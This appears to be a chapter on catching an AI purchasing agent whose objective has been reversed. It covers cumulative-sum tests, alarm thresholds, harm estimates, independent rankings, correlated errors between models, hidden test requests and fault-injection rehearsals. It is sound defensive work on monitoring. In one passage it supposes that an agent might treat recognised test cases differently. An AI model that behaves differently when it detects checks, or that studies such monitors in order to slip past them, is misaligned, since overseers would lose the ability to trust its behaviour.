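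| Choices compared with an independent ranking | Agreement falls from 70% to 30% | After about 40 minutes | £8,100 |

Matching the paperwork doesn't catch the fault because the supplier delivers the part and bills the agreed price. The spending limits don't catch it either, because the agent's purchases are only slightly overpriced and the fault stays within the limits, as at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma. Lowering the daily cap to £700,000 saves almost nothing, and the lower cap would also trip on any day when a correctly working agent made more than 350 purchases.

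A fingerprint of the code would stop the agent before its first bad purchase, but only if nobody had approved the faulty edit.

The last check uses a small, separate program that ranks the two quotes by delivery date and an outside price list. It has no data on quality, so it agrees with the healthy agent only 70% of the time. An agent with a flipped objective picks the other quote each time, so agreement drops to 30%.

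The company can't block every purchase on which the two disagree, because that would block 96 good purchases on a healthy day. It needs a way to add up weak evidence.

### The cumulative-sum test

The company can keep a running score. Each disagreement adds a point and each agreement subtracts one, but the score never goes below zero. While the agent is healthy, agreements outnumber disagreements and the score stays near zero. After the flip, the score climbs by an average of 0.4 points per purchase, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 11.

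Without the floor at zero, one healthy day would lower the score to about −128, and the inverted agent could then work for a whole day before the score got back to zero.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed this test in 1954 for the general case. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, set it out as follows. Let *f*₀(*x*) be the probability of an observation *x* from a healthy system and *f*₁(*x*) its probability from a faulty one. Each observation contributes

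*z* = ln [*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)]

and the running score *T* is updated by the rule

*T*(new) = max(0, *T*(old) + *z*)

with an alarm when *T* exceeds a threshold *b*. In the example, a disagreement has probability 0.3 before the flip and 0.7 after it, so it contributes ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.847. An agreement contributes −0.847. Counting in whole points is the same test in different units.

The threshold *b* controls how often the check trips falsely. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) proves that, for a variant of the test, a healthy system runs for an average of at least *e*^*b* observations before a false trip. The same bound applies to the original test. If the company accepts one false trip per 10,000 purchases, or about one every 31 working days, then *b* = ln 10,000, or about 9.2. Eleven points of 0.847 each total about 9.3, just over the threshold.

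Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this kind are close to the best possible when false trips are rare. The average delay before detection is roughly *b*/*D*, where *D* is the average contribution per observation once the fault has begun. (*D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that OpenAI's drift penalty also measured.) Here

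*D* = 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339

so detection takes about 9.2/0.339, or 27 purchases. At 40 an hour, that is about 41 minutes and £8,100.

These formulas are slightly cautious. An exact calculation for this example shows that a threshold of ten points would be enough. It would give one false trip in about 21,000 purchases and detect the flip after an average of 23. A simpler rule, which trips after eight disagreements in a row, has almost the same rate of false trips but takes about 54 purchases to detect the flip, because a single chance agreement resets its count.

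Limiting false trips to one per 100,000 purchases would delay detection by only about seven purchases, or £2,000. Improving the ranking would help much more. If the ranking agreed with the healthy agent 90% of the time and with the inverted one 10% of the time, detection would take about five purchases. This fits Ray's result that only better information can improve the trade-off between missed faults and false trips.

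### Partial flips and other complications

Suppose the reversed code handles only one purchase in four. Agreement then falls to 60% instead of 30%, and

*D* = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) − 0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.0226

Detection takes about 408 purchases, or just over ten working hours. The agent now overpays by an average of only £75 per purchase, but the loss before detection is about £31,000, nearly four times the loss with the complete flip.

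Even that figure assumes the company has set up the test to look for a fall to 60%. The version designed for 30% would do much worse, because with 60% agreement its score still falls more often than it rises. It would need about 1,230 purchases to reach 11 points by chance, and the company would have lost £92,000 by then.

Wang and Xie describe the common solution of running several tests in parallel, each designed for a different fault. If the company allows each of two tests one false trip per 20,000 purchases, detection takes about 29 purchases for the complete flip and 439 for the partial one. If the flip affects only one category of part, keeping a separate score for each category would be better still. The test would detect the flip after about 27 purchases in that category, at a loss of £8,100.

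The calculations make several assumptions that may not hold:

- **The company knows the healthy rate of agreement.** A rate measured after the flip would make 30% look normal, so the company should check it on purchases that experienced buyers have reviewed.
- **Purchases are independent of each other.** If the outside price list is out of date for one supplier, ten orders involving that supplier could raise the score quickly without any fault in the agent.
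- **The rate changes once and stays changed.** A fault that comes and goes gives the score time to fall back.
- **The ranking does not share the agent's fault.**

The limit on false trips is also an average, so a healthy agent would have up to about a 3% chance of a false trip on any given day, including its first.

### Estimating the harm

An alarm does not stop the losses by itself. A rough estimate for a fault with a steady rate of harm is

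harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt) + cost of unfinished work

Suppose the company's staff take 30 minutes to investigate the alarm and three minutes to stop the agent, and then spend £1,000 sorting out half-finished orders:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 41 minutes | £8,100 |
| Decide to stop | 30 minutes | £6,000 |
| Halt the agent | 3 minutes | £600 |
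| Settle unfinished orders | After the halt | £1,000 |
| Total | | £15,700 |

Pausing purchases automatically when the alarm goes off would save most of the £6,600 that the company loses while staff decide and act. It would also cause roughly one unnecessary pause a month, which would delay about 20 purchases if staff took half an hour to clear it. That trade-off is worthwhile for machine parts, but it might not be for a hospital that needs blood.

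The estimate also shows where an improvement would help. At AXA Rosenberg, detecting the error and deciding to disclose it took almost all the time, so a faster off switch would have made no difference. Knight needed both a better check and a faster halt. An early estimate of Knight's losses using the formula would have been too low, because the fault spread to more servers. The formula also requires a rate of harm, which is hard to estimate for an agent that writes emails.

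### Why the ranking must be independent

If the ranking program used the agent's reversed scores, it would agree with every purchase and the test would never trip. The gate that relied on version numbers written by the model had a milder form of this problem in the database experiments by Zheng and colleagues. Most of its failures came from models that often miscopied the number. One small model did so in 43.7% of its proposals, and the gate let through harmful changes in 14.7% of its decisions on them.

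*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent cannot in general discover such a reversal from its own rewards. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.9 for buying from supplier A and 0.1 for buying from supplier B. Those rewards may be correct, or the true values may be 0.1 and 0.9, with a fault subtracting each from 1 before the agent receives it. The agent observes the same thing in both cases. Over 100 purchases, any strategy's true totals in the two cases add up to 100, so a strategy that earns 90 in one case earns only 10 in the other.

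The theorem allows any kind of corruption, but Everitt and colleagues also consider a milder case in which only a few situations have corrupt rewards. Even an agent that knows this and tries to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. It can observe each situation's reward only from within that situation, so it has no other source to check a corrupt reward against.

The remedy is to observe the same reward through other sources. The agent can learn the true value if at least one of its sources is known to be reliable, or if it has more than 2*q* sources and at most *q* of them are corrupt. For example, if the company knows that at most one of its price lists is wrong, three lists are enough, because at least two will show the correct price.

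Two sources can't settle which of them is wrong, but a disagreement may be enough to justify a stop. In the Airbus A310, two separate programs controlled the flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals near Gothenburg and turned the lights red if they disagreed. Both examples come from Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), which tested whether separately written programs really do fail independently. (John Knight, a computer scientist, had no connection with Knight Capital.)

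Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing it with each other. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million random cases and checked its answers against a well-tested reference program. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

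Some of the shared errors were misunderstandings of geometry. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, which suggests that some parts of the problem were harder than others.

AI programmers have a similar weakness. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 shared failures, when about 115 were expected. They traced many of these to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Still, majority voting among three programs reduced average failures per million cases from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of all possible groups of three had no failures.

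*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of the expected amount.

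Using a second language model as the checker raises the same concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A different kind of AI judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model.

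These findings matter more for a shared misunderstanding than for an accidental minus sign in one program, because a second model wouldn't inherit the programmer's typing error. If the instructions ask for suppliers to be rated from 1 to 5 without saying which end is better, two models might well both treat 5 as best when the company meant 1. The person who writes the ranking program should therefore get its purpose directly from the buyers, not from the agent's documentation.

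### When results come late or have no score

Suppose the agent chooses suppliers for year-long contracts, and the company learns only at the end whether a supplier was good. The independent ranking may be little better than guesswork, and waiting for results would be ruinous, since even a delay of 30 working days would cost £2.9 million at the original rate of loss.

**Test cases with known answers** avoid the wait. Every half hour, the company could give the agent a made-up request with one clearly better supplier. If a healthy agent gets 99% of these right, the chance of it getting two in a row wrong is 1 in 10,000. An inverted agent would get nearly all of them wrong, so the company would usually detect it within an hour, at a loss of up to £12,000. The test requests have to pass through the same code as real ones, and a gate has to discard the resulting orders. The requests must also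 look ordinary, since an agent that recognised them might treat them differently. For an agent that answers emails, a test case could be a complaint from a customer who is plainly entitled to a refund.

**Sampled human review** covers cases that are harder to invent. A buyer could review one in 20 purchases, chosen at random, or 16 a day. If the buyer agrees with the healthy agent 90% of the time and with the inverted one 10% of the time, the cumulative-sum test needs about five reviews to detect the inversion. That takes 2.6 hours, by which time the loss is about £31,000. The buyer should choose between the two quotes before seeing which one the agent picked, because otherwise they could start approving its choices without thinking.

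Sampling is poor at finding rare faults. If only one purchase in 100 is bad, 16 reviews a day will include a bad one about once every six days, and the buyer may put it down to bad luck.

A company can learn from disagreement between AI judges even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two judges label the same 100 replies as good or bad and disagree on 40. At least one judge must have made 20 or more mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to find every set of scores consistent with the judges' answers. Those sets include ones in which the judges make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't prove that either judge is right.

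### Flipping the sign on purpose

The company can test its checks by reversing the agent's objective in a copy of the agent. Software engineers already test systems by deliberately causing failures, a practice known as chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix, which did this to its live systems to see whether they would keep working.

A sign-flip rehearsal could go as follows:

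1. Copy the agent, its checks and its stop procedure, and connect the copy to a dummy payment service.
2. Run it normally for a few hundred purchases to measure the healthy rate of agreement.
3. Reverse the scores without telling the staff on duty when this will happen.
4. Record when the alarm sounds, when someone decides to stop the agent and when the last payment goes out.
5. List the unfinished orders and settle them.

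This replaces the guesses in the harm estimate with measurements. If the alarm takes many more than 27 purchases to go off, the ranking is less informative than the company thought, or it shares some of the agent's code.

The company should repeat the exercise with the reversal in different places, such as the price feed, the written instructions and the scoring code. Reversing the price feed is particularly useful. If agreement does not fall, the ranking program probably uses the same feed. A partial flip is also worth trying because it is much harder to detect with this test.

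Researchers have published many fault-injection tests of AI agents, but these mostly corrupt the agent's surroundings. In tests by Dip and colleagues, for example, a faulty database returns the same wrong count when the agent queries it again. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) corrupts communication between agents. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flips two bits in one of a model's stored weights and leaves the tools intact. This is closer to damaging the objective, but random bit flips are unlikely to reverse it cleanly. None of this work appears to include a test that deliberately inverts an agent's objective and times the response.

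Existing tests show why silence matters. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups averaged 8.6 to 10 passes out of 10 tests when the fault was in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, which is now well behind the best, so newer agents may do better.

Finding the cause is also hard. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), language models had low accuracy at identifying injected faults from records of agents' runs. Adding a matching record of a healthy run raised detection of one fault, an overfull context, by up to 55 percentage points, but did not solve the case of a bypassed safeguard. A company should therefore not count on automatic diagnosis to shorten the time to decide, and a time limit like OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more dependable.

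A rehearsal can also give false reassurance, and *SSCBench* (2026) examines whether fault-injection tests of agents provide valid evidence. If the reversed code never runs, for example, the agent will behave perfectly and the staff may conclude that it is robust. They should confirm that the copy is choosing the worse quotes before they judge the checks.

The reversal must also stay out of the live system. A permanent "invert" setting would make testing easier, but someone could activate it by accident, as happened with Knight's Power Peg. The company should build the reversed version separately, delete it after the test, and compare the live agent's fingerprint with the approved one before the next purchase.
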